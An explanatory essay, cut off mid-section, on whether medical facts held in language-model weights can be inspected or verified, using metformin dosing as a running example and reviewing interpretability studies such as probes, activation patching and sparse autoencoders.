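# Whether Medical Knowledge Stored in Neural Network Weights Can Be Inspected or Verified

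## What it means to inspect or verify knowledge held in weights

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. It can answer a medical question from a document it has just retrieved or purely from its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns input into output. An answer from the weights doesn't come from a document that a reader can check, and in medicine a wrong answer can injure someone. Researchers have several partial solutions, which involve reading the weights, tracing the answer to a source, or checking whether the answer is true.

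Suppose a patient with type 2 diabetes has an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter) of 38 mL/min, compared with 90 or more for healthy kidneys. An ordinary dosing question is how much metformin, the usual first drug for this disease, the patient may take in a day.

In the UK, a pharmacist can look up how kidney function limits the dose of metformin in emc's *Glucophage 500 mg film coated tablets*, an entry in an online collection of official product information. Its table gives a maximum daily dose of 2000 mg for patients with a glomerular filtration rate of 45 to 59 mL/min and 1000 mg for those at 30 to 44. Patients below 30 should not take the drug. The page shows the date of its last update, 22 December 2025, and has a link for reporting suspected side effects to the regulator.

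The British National Formulary (BNF), a prescribing handbook, has similar entries and gives more information about who is responsible for them. Its publisher, Pharmaceutical Press, names the committee members in the book, along with the outside doctors, pharmacists, nurses and dentists who advise on content. Each drug entry covers the doses for each use and any special advice for patients with kidney impairment (Gardner, 2025, *Development of a BNF drug monograph*). Pharmaceutical Press (2026) also publishes a list of changes, such as a new age range for vitamins A, C and D.

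Handbooks can be wrong. According to Chemist+Druggist's *New BNF's authors defend errors*, one edition omitted the intravenous doses of the antiviral aciclovir for certain uses, and the BNF team published the correction on its website. The metformin rule was too strict for years. US labels used to rule out the drug for women with a blood creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL or more and for men with 1.5 or more, according to The Medical Letter (2016). Doctors outside the FDA petitioned it in 2012 and 2013. In April 2016 the agency replaced creatinine with eGFR and relaxed the rule, in a dated notice that lists both petitions and the studies behind the decision (FDA, 2016). Europe followed in December. EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016) records that the official texts had varied between countries and no longer matched clinical guidelines. The handbooks lagged behind the evidence,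 but anyone can find out when the rule changed, who asked for the change and on what grounds.

A language model asked the same question with web search switched off might reply 1000 mg a day. That matches the UK entry, but the model has no entry that a reader can open, and its answer has no author or revision date. If the number were wrong, there would be no line for the developer to delete.

### What the weights are, and who can see them

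A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, each of which transforms the numbers using its own weights. The temporary numbers produced along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next. The weights stay the same for every input, but the activations depend on the input, so they change if the eGFR in a question about metformin is 28 instead of 38.

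The weights get most of their content in pretraining. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network, the network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable in future. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) examined one open training corpus of around 3 trillion tokens. If a corpus has enough sentences about metformin and kidneys, weights that favour the right number predict those sentences better. Some trace of the metformin rule then ends up spread over many weights, without anyone having stored it in a specific place. Later rounds of training shape how the model replies. Parametric knowledge is the usual name for what a model can state from its weights alone, without being given a document.

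Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, but it doesn't work as a revision date, and individual facts in the weights seem to have no dependable date. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from successive versions of clinical guidelines. If the cutoff worked as a revision date, accuracy should hold steady up to it and then drop. Instead, accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, including guidelines from well before the cutoff, perhaps because recent advice has had less time to spread through the training text. When the researchers asked what an older guideline had recommended, accuracy fell to between a quarter and roughly half of its level on current advice.

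What outsiders can inspect depends on what the developer releases. They can send text to a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and read its replies, but only the company can read the weights and activations. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 or China's DeepSeek-V3, and record every activation while it answers. Developers of open-weight models usually still keep the training text secret. OLMo 2 is an exception because its weights and training text are both public. This allowed Vladika and colleagues to search the training text for Cochrane reviews (systematic summaries of medical evidence), and they found that older reviews appeared more often.

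Access to a model's weights also doesn't make them understandable. DeepSeek-V3 is released as 685 billion readable numbers, but a pharmacist could study them for a lifetime without finding what they encode about metformin.

### Four questions behind "black box"

Clinicians and ethicists have raised different complaints about this for some time. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, use "black box" for the difficulty of tracing why a model produced a particular output, which makes it harder to analyse errors and build trust. They add that the model behind a chat window can change without the user knowing. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, worry about patients who bring AI advice whose assumptions and data sources the doctor can hardly examine. They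 want such advice to include the platform's name, its data sources, a date and a statement of uncertainty, which can all be provided without inspecting the network. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 24 studies of models that inform patients, mostly older versions of ChatGPT, and reported unreliable citations and unclear liability.

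There are at least four separate questions in here:

- What does the model hold? Is the metformin rule in there in any usable form?
- What did it use for this answer? Reading either the contents or the computation from weights and activations is inspection.
- Where did that come from? This is provenance: the training text or fetched document from which the answer came.
- Is it true, and does it fit this patient? Establishing that is verification, whatever the provenance.

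Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Suppose a researcher asks about metformin in fifty different wordings, with eGFRs across the whole range, and gets the right dose every time. The model evidently encodes the rule, but it may still have answered this particular question with a cruder shortcut that happens to give the same number, such as halving a common 2000 mg dose for anyone with poor kidney function. Even if an experiment on the activations shows that the answer did depend on the eGFR, the cut-offs could have come from the official entry, a student's revision notes or a forum post, and they could be out of date.

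A search of the training text might turn up the old American label, an official source for the advice that every woman with a creatinine of 1.4 should avoid metformin. That ban no longer stands, so finding the source would not show that the advice is still correct. A pharmacist who opens the UK entry and finds 1000 mg has checked the dose in a minute but learned nothing about the network.

Even then, whether a dosing claim is true depends on the country and the patient. For a patient new to metformin whose eGFR is between 30 and 45, 1000 mg a day is acceptable in the UK, but the FDA recommends against starting the drug at all. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* (Dworakowska, Małyszko and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) also points out that laboratories routinely report kidney function scaled to a standard body size, while dosing depends on the patient's actual function. A doctor who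 uses the reported figure can therefore read the dosing table correctly and still choose the wrong dose.

Real systems can cite good sources and still give wrong answers. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free AI services for antibiotic doses in three cases of kidney failure, between July and September 2025, and compared the replies with doses the investigators had agreed on from the literature. Some of the services look up documents, so the study did not test weights alone. Perplexity's sources were all real and suited to the patient, and its doses matched 69% of the time. Claude's doses also matched 69% of the time, though it cited sources in only a third of its answers and one of the six was invented. ChatGPT's sources were all real, but its doses matched only 50% of the time. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, also cited only real sources, and its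 doses matched 94% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from only three cases, and they depend heavily on the reference used. Claude's match rate fell to 28% when its doses were compared with Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals use.

The work that made medical language models famous did not clearly separate the four questions. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced Med-PaLM, a medical version of a model with 540 billion weights. The evidence for "encode" came from exam questions and clinicians' ratings of written answers, not from examining the weights. The raters found that about 93% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus, the same as for clinicians' answers, but that 19% contained inappropriate or incorrect material, compared with 1% of the clinicians' answers.

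Testing a model with questions is a reasonable way to show that it holds some knowledge, much as an exam does for a student. It doesn't show where an answer came from or how the model reached it. The Med-PaLM paper acknowledged that answers might reflect past consensus, and it listed grounding in authoritative sources as something still to be developed. A few months later, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presented Med-PaLM 2, which raised the score on US licensing-exam questions from 67.2% to 86.5%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a higher exam score is still the same kind of evidence.

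Theories of storage, studies of model internals and experiments that alter models provide evidence about what a model holds and uses. Audits of citations and attempts to trace answers to their sources address provenance. Trials with clinicians and tests of results assess whether the answers are good, mostly without examining the network's internals.

### Why medicine raises the stakes

Medical advice goes out of date, sometimes within a year. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* gives a clear example.

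This 2026 paper uses the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced urothelial cancer. The 2024 European urology guideline advised doctors to consider it for certain patients, but the 2025 edition dropped that advice after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model that learned the 2024 text correctly would now be wrong, even though its source was excellent.

Reversals of this sort are common. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions that Cochrane reviewers had taken up more than once, and in 512 of them the verdict had changed. Eight models from 2023 to early 2025 gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of these. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one about a third of the time, so the result is better evidence of weak knowledge than of retained outdated knowledge. A multiple-choice test by Guan and colleagues gives stronger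 evidence of retention, because when GPT-5 chose a wrong treatment, it was usually one that used to be right. The model chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15% and the made-up wrong options only 3%.

Giving a model the updated evidence reduces errors from outdated knowledge but doesn't eliminate them. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the updated evidence for 1,709 guideline revisions, 152 of which changed a dose or schedule. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98% of the revisions and fully applied 78%. Another AI model graded the answers, and some of the shortfall consists of small omissions, but about one answer in twelve was clinically incorrect even with the right evidence.

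More metformin than the kidneys can clear raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a rare emergency that needs hospital treatment. In the antibiotic cases, Microsoft's Copilot twice proposed 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who was producing no urine, and Hambrick and colleagues warn that too much of that drug can poison the nervous system. They also hold that the clinician remains responsible when AI advice contributes to an injury. A doctor who relied on the weights can produce only a chat transcript instead of a dated page from the handbook, and in the same study, asking the same question again often gave a different dose.

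## How a network stores a medical fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, such as from "metformin" to the end of a question about its dose. The feed-forward part, which holds about two-thirds of the weights, then processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) argues that the feed-forward part works much like a lookup table.

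Each row of the table has a key and a value, both of them long lists of numbers. The layer compares the incoming activations x with every key by taking the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A function f sets negative results to zero. The layer then adds up all the values, each multiplied by how well its key matched:

output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

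If one key matched only questions about metformin at an eGFR of 30 to 44, and its value made "1000" more probable, a researcher could print the rows and check them against the handbook.

Geva and colleagues tested how close a real model comes to this. Their model had 16 layers, each with 4,096 key-value pairs, and was trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 keys at random, collected the 25 snippets of training text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in a time range.

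However, the average key had 3.6 patterns, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was not the top word for any single value in it. The prediction came from the sum of the values, so reading the pairs one at a time would not have revealed it. A follow-up, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), compares the pairs favourably with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading activations, but a pair can be readable without storing just one fact.

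### Three drugs in six weights

The mixing is easiest to see in a simpler model, the linear associative memory, which has no separate rows. It adds all the key-value pairs into a single grid of weights:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a grid made by multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key. To look something up, the network multiplies W by a key. According to the formula in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), this returns the right value plus every other value multiplied by the dot product of its own key and the key being looked up. Recall is exact only if all the keys are at right angles to one another, which makes these dot products zero.

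Suppose a tiny network has to remember what kind of drug metformin, aciclovir and cefepime are, and has only two numbers for each key. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so three keys have to overlap. Here they are 120 degrees apart:

| Drug | Key | Class | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | (1, 0) | Diabetes drug | (2, 2, −1) |
| Aciclovir | (−0.5, 0.87) | Antiviral | (2, −1, 2) |
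| Cefepime | (−0.5, −0.87) | Antibiotic | (−1, 2, 2) |

Adding the three terms gives a W with the rows (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0). Each of these six weights combines contributions from more than one drug. The 1.5 in the top left corner is the sum of 2 from metformin, −1 from aciclovir and 0.5 from cefepime. The 0 in the bottom right corner is the sum of equal and opposite contributions from aciclovir and cefepime.

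The dot product of any two of these keys is −0.5, so looking up metformin returns v₁ − 0.5v₂ − 0.5v₃, which is (1.5, 1.5, −3) instead of the stored (2, 2, −1). This is good enough for a language model, which only has to rank the candidates. The dot product of the output with "diabetes drug" is 9, and with each of the other two classes it is −4.5, so the right class ranks first by a wide margin.

Suppose a developer tries to remove the metformin fact by subtracting its entire term from W. Looking up metformin then returns −0.5v₂ − 0.5v₃, which scores 0 for "diabetes drug" and −4.5 for each of the other answers, so the network still gives the deleted answer. The subtraction also unintentionally changes the outputs for aciclovir and cefepime.

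The three keys add up to zero, so the three outputs add up to zero whatever the weights are. No edit to the weights can therefore change one output without changing at least one of the others.

### Why large networks tolerate the overlap

An overlap of 0.5 is much larger than it needs to be in a large network. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the width of the model that Geva and colleagues studied, typically have a dot product with a magnitude of around 0.03. A network can therefore represent far more things than it has dimensions, if some interference is tolerable. Researchers call this superposition. Some interference always remains, and it grows as the network stores more facts. Setting negative matches to zero would remove all the interference in the three-drug example if each drug had its own row, but among thousands of keys, about half of the accidental overlaps are positive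 and would remain.

How many facts a network can store depends on what counts as successful recall. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 weights can return at most 1,024 unrelated values exactly. If the right answer only has to score higher than all the others, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives the limit for large networks as p log p = d²/2, where p is the number of pairs and d the number of dimensions. For d = 1,024, that is roughly 48,000 pairs. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that random, overlapping keys let a network store nearly as many facts as it has weights, while keys at strict right angles waste capacity. Pretraining rewards only correct predictions, so it favors packing facts together over keeping them separate.

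It is also somewhat uncertain where the facts are stored. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a small theoretical model that stores all of a subject's attributes superposed in the list of numbers representing its name, while the feed-forward part only selects the attribute needed to answer the question. If real models do this, the metformin rule might be stored partly in the numbers for "metformin", mixed with everything else about the drug.

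### What fits and what comes out

A network can store a fact and still be unable to retrieve it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this using short biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half.

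When each person had only one biography, the models could recite it almost perfectly but answered just 9.7% of the questions. With five versions per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Making the models larger did not help if the wording never varied.

In models trained on one biography per person, simple classifiers could recover almost no information about the employer from the activations when the model had read only the person's name. They could recover it just before the employer's name, once the model had read the birth date, university and other details. The models had failed because they linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person.

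In medicine, the concern is a fact that appears in only one official wording. A warning about a rarely used drug may appear on hundreds of websites, all copied from the same label. A model trained on them might complete the label's sentence correctly but fail when a doctor asks about the same danger within a case history. Real training text makes this failure less likely than it was in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, because it discusses common drugs in many different ways. They also found that varied biographies for some people improved the model's answers about others, so varied writing about common drugs may improve answers about rare ones.

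Lack of storage capacity is a less likely explanation for errors in large models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a newer figure of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues (2025) and treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

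However, the 2-bit figure requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. At 100 appearances, it drops to 1 bit. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, much like putting a trusted website's name in front of it, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A developer who cares about rare diseases could do this with little effort.

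In the same experiments, the models lost no knowledge when each weight was rounded to 8 bits. At that precision, their knowledge took up a quarter of the available storage, which is dense for a system that nobody designed as a database.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that retrieving facts is now a larger problem for models than storing them. The paper tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it given the preceding text in the article, and as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

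Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after success on all four questions. The facts weren't specifically medical, and the researchers left out any that change over time, which would exclude a lot of dosing advice. Still, the failures were concentrated in obscure facts and unusual ways of asking, and difficult clinical questions often involve both.

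### Questions asked backwards

The metformin table lists doses by kidney function. A doctor might instead need to know how far the eGFR of a patient already taking 2000 mg a day can fall before the dose has to come down. The UK table, read from right to left, gives the answer as 45. A model that learned the rule only from kidney function to dose may be unable to answer the reverse question.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed the work, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first instead, accuracy on the same kind of question was zero. The model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because they all kept the original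 order.

They also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the reversal problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They trained models on text in both directions, which mostly helped.

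*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding training recipe that raised a one-billion-weight model's score on reversed questions from near zero to 50%, so training can reduce the curse. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports little sign of a single fact that works both ways inside models whose training had mitigated the curse. The forward and reverse forms seemed to be stored separately. If that holds for large models, a developer who corrects the answer for "metformin at an eGFR of 38" could leave an outdated answer in place for the same question asked in reverse.

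Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so a clinician can get around this problem by pasting in the dosing table. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug is making a patient confused can also list the patient's drugs in the question, so that the model only has to recall each drug's side effects.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models recognised the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests as well as the answers to direct ones, even when they couldn't produce the reversed answers unaided. High scores on multiple-choice medical exams may therefore overstate what a model can produce at the bedside.

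A model should not reverse every statement it learns. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always give a valid inverse. Metformin can cause lactic acidosis, but a patient with lactic acidosis has not necessarily taken metformin.

### Reading the weights directly

Most researchers who look inside models study activations. A smaller group studies the weights themselves, and their most direct attempt to undo the mixing is parameter decomposition, which is meant to split a grid like W back into the terms that went into it.

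Arithmetic alone can't separate a network's weights into the facts it learned. The six weights in the drug example are also the sum of two key-value pairs, with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), so we can't tell from the weights that the network learned three facts. Researchers therefore look at which pieces of the weights matter when the model processes real text. They train the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them, and switching off any combination of the others doesn't change the output. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025, and Bushnaq and colleagues made it more practical later that year, but both groups worked mainly with toy networks.

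In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first complete decomposition of a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million weights and were left with about 10,000 active pieces, of which around 205 matter for a typical token. Many have a recognisable function, such as responding to forms of "to be" or to the titles of scientific papers. The researchers also changed by hand which emoticons the model predicts.

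The decomposed model is far from a perfect copy. With all its pieces switched on, it predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With just the supposedly important pieces on, it did only as well as the original had after 8% to 12%. The researchers could also wreck the output by searching for the worst combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces to remove, so a safety inspector would want to know what those pieces do.

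The experiment closest to finding a single fact is in Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They looked only for the pieces that a model uses to complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", instead of decomposing the whole model. The model had 85 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They could erase either completion, or swap the two so that the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd", with almost no effect on other text. In a big enough network, an edit can therefore be much cleaner than the three-drug example suggests. They warn that short memorised phrases are an easy target and that knowledge about the world will be harder.

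So far, researchers have decomposed only parts of larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, but only one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights in a few hundred matrices. To test whether the resulting pieces were meaningful, they gave an AI judge four snippets of text that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time with their pieces and 22% of the time with pieces from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. Guessing would give 20%.

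*DV-Lens* (2026) covers more models by translating directions in the weights into vocabulary words. Its summary score closely tracks how 48 models rank on benchmarks, but a ranking doesn't show whether a particular dosing rule is stored in a model's weights.

The alternative is to train a network that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, in the sparsest case about 999 out of every 1,000. For 20 simple coding tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal ability. The complete mechanism for closing a quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. The model counted brackets using an average over the preceding text, from which the researchers correctly predicted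 that a long enough list would cause errors.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later examined single weights in sparse models. An AI system wrote a short description of when each weight matters, and the researchers tested the description on new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still lacked a reliable description.

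Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. The researchers had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reported the same limit.

None of these studies used a medical model, and nobody seems to have published a decomposition of one. DeepSeek-V3 is about 10,000 times the size of the largest language model that Bushnaq and colleagues have fully decomposed.

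### Whether anyone could build an index

The theory explains why a model has no index. Overlapping storage holds more facts, and nothing in training discourages it. But the theory doesn't rule out building an index afterwards. In the drug example, the facts overlap in W, but anyone with the three keys can still recover them, because multiplying W by each key gives the right class the highest score. The capacity results limit how many facts fit into the weights, but they don't measure how hard those facts are to find.

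Finding the keys is the hardest part in a real model. Earlier layers compute them from the whole question, so rewording the question may change the key somewhat, and reversing it may require a separate key. There is also no obvious way to tell when a list of keys is complete, which matters if a hospital wants to be sure that no outdated dose remains in the model. A targeted search for the dosing rules of a few hundred drugs looks more realistic than indexing everything the model stores. In language models, though, Vigouroux and Sharkey have tried their targeted method only on the two lines of Python code and on CSS, the language that sets the look of web pages.

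## Studies that read a medical model's internal states

Studying activations is a smaller task than reading the weights. A researcher can examine the activations while the model processes one question about metformin, without first finding everything the weights store about the drug.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model registers that a patient's kidneys are failing. A researcher writes a few thousand patient descriptions, labels each one by whether the eGFR is below 45, runs them through the model and saves the activations h from one layer. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight of its own and adds up the results:

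score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

Training adjusts the probe's weights (w) and bias (b) until patients with poor kidney function tend to score higher than the rest. The researcher then tests the probe on descriptions that were not used in training.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one hospital note in 17 is about heart disease, and a probe detects these notes with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that catches 80% of the heart notes also flags about 17% of the others, which makes more than three false alarms for every correct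 flag.

A good score shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. In the kidney example, it is also weak evidence of medical knowledge, because the description included the eGFR, and the probe might work just as well on a model that had never encountered the metformin table. To test for a stored fact, the researcher would have to probe for something that isn't in the prompt, such as the maximum dose, and use drugs the probe wasn't trained on.

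### Which layers a medical answer needs

The crudest way to test whether a layer matters is layer removal, which skips the layer and passes its input directly to the next one. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, did this to five open-weight models and had GPT-4o grade the resulting answers from 1 (unchanged) to 10 (gibberish). If removing a layer turns an answer about metformin's side effects into gibberish, the model needed that layer, but possibly for grammar rather than pharmacology. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the layer was unused, since other layers may have compensated. Removing a layer did little damage to the answers of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, but badly damaged those of Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma.

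Activation patching is more precise because it compares two prompts that differ in one detail. In one of the pairs that Marinescu and colleagues used, a patient has chest pain and shortness of breath, and the expected diagnosis is angina. In the other prompt the patient has chest pain and a cough, and the expected diagnosis is pneumonia. The researcher runs the angina prompt and saves the activations, then runs the pneumonia prompt with one layer's output replaced by the saved version. If the answer moves towards angina, that layer carried some of the difference between the two patients. The score is

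patching effect = (patched − pneumonia run) / (angina run − pneumonia run)

where each term is the model's preference for "angina" over "pneumonia". If the preference is 4 in the angina run, −2 in the pneumonia run and 1 after patching, the effect is 3/6, so that layer restores half of the difference.

Marinescu and colleagues combined these two methods with two others. One projects the activations onto two dimensions to check whether similar drugs or diseases land near each other. The other calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each layer's weights. In Llama, which has 70 billion weights and 80 layers numbered from 0, they located a patient's age in layers 0 to 5, symptoms in 0 to 9 and 15 to 40, diseases in 0 to 5 or possibly 27 to 37, and drugs in 15 to 45. They could narrow doses only to layers 0 to 40, about half the model, and they call that result inconclusive.

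The dose prompts were also very different from real prescribing. In one pair, a patient takes either 5 mg or 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and the model has to answer "stable" or "dead". Patching effects should normally lie between 0 and 1, but for doses the best layer averaged 2.64 in Llama and 7.33 in Qwen-32B, with a spread of 12.29 in Qwen-32B. Scores like these can arise when the two original answers barely differ, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In another test, the researchers gave Llama 50 doses of potassium chloride, from the recommended 1,500 mg to a deadly 20,000 mg. The activations formed two groups, but these didn't match Llama's answers about whether the patient would live or die, and the researchers write that they don't understand why.

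The findings about age are clearer. A straight-line fit to Llama's activations at the best layer recovers the patient's age almost perfectly. But at layer 37, the activations jump between ages 17 and 18. The researchers suggest that Llama may treat young people as a separate group and might show biases about them. That concern is reasonable because patients' bodies don't change abruptly at 18, but the researchers leave the question of whether the jump affects any medical answer to later work.

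Some of the other patterns may not be medical. Marinescu and colleagues report that disease progression looks circular in Llama, with late stages of an illness represented close to good health. For Parkinson's disease, stage 7 was the closest to health at most layers. The prompts for health and stage 7 begin "Someone is healthy" and "Someone is unable to walk", while the five prompts in between begin "Someone has" or "Someone experiences". Llama may have grouped sentences with the same verb.

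I am also cautious about the map as a whole, because for three of the four methods, the procedure selects the layers that score in the top quarter and would produce a map even if all the layers contributed about equally. The researchers acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check against and rely on agreement between methods. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most analyses pointed to the second half of the network instead of the first, so a hospital that switched models would need a new map.

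Even a successful patch can be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which patching changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using before the intervention. Removing information that a model uses can also leave the answer unchanged, because the model has a backup.

### Seventeen disease chapters

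Patching a whole layer moves many things at once, because the activations mix concepts in much the same way as the weights mix facts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to unmix them. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from the few entries that remain:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

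Each entry in z is a feature, and each d is that feature's direction in the activations. One sparse autoencoder for the model Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, of which only 100 are active at a time. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations with few active features. Someone then has to name each feature based on the text that activates it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a name that fits one set of texts may fail on another.

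The most thorough medical use of the method so far is *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers avoided the naming problem by using the diagnosis codes that trained hospital coders already assign from a patient's notes after discharge, for records and billing. They sorted 8,617 discharge notes from a public American database by main diagnosis into 17 broad chapters, such as infections, cancers and circulatory disease. For each chapter, they averaged the features over notes inside it, subtracted the average over notes outside it, and decoded the difference into a direction in the activations, which they call a concept center.

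All eleven open-weight models tested, which had between 4 and 30 billion weights, had a feature for each chapter that identified its notes. At the best layer, the single best feature did this with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. An ordinary probe using all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so one feature captures most of what a probe can find. Directions from the Qwen models also worked on questions written by patients, though they lost between 14% and 55% of their advantage over guessing.

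The notes included the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so the answer was often written in the text. The researchers checked whether the features respond only to disease names. Of the ten best features for a chapter, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 responded to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" in the Qwen models, and at most 0.6 responded to full notes from the neighbouring chapter. The features therefore seem to track the whole clinical story, but they only show what a note is about, which doesn't establish that the model knows the right treatment.

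To test whether the models use these directions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They asked each model to pick a note's chapter from 17 lettered options and measured how much adding the chapter's direction raised the probability of the correct letter. They used half of the notes to choose the layer and steering strength, and the other half to measure the effect.

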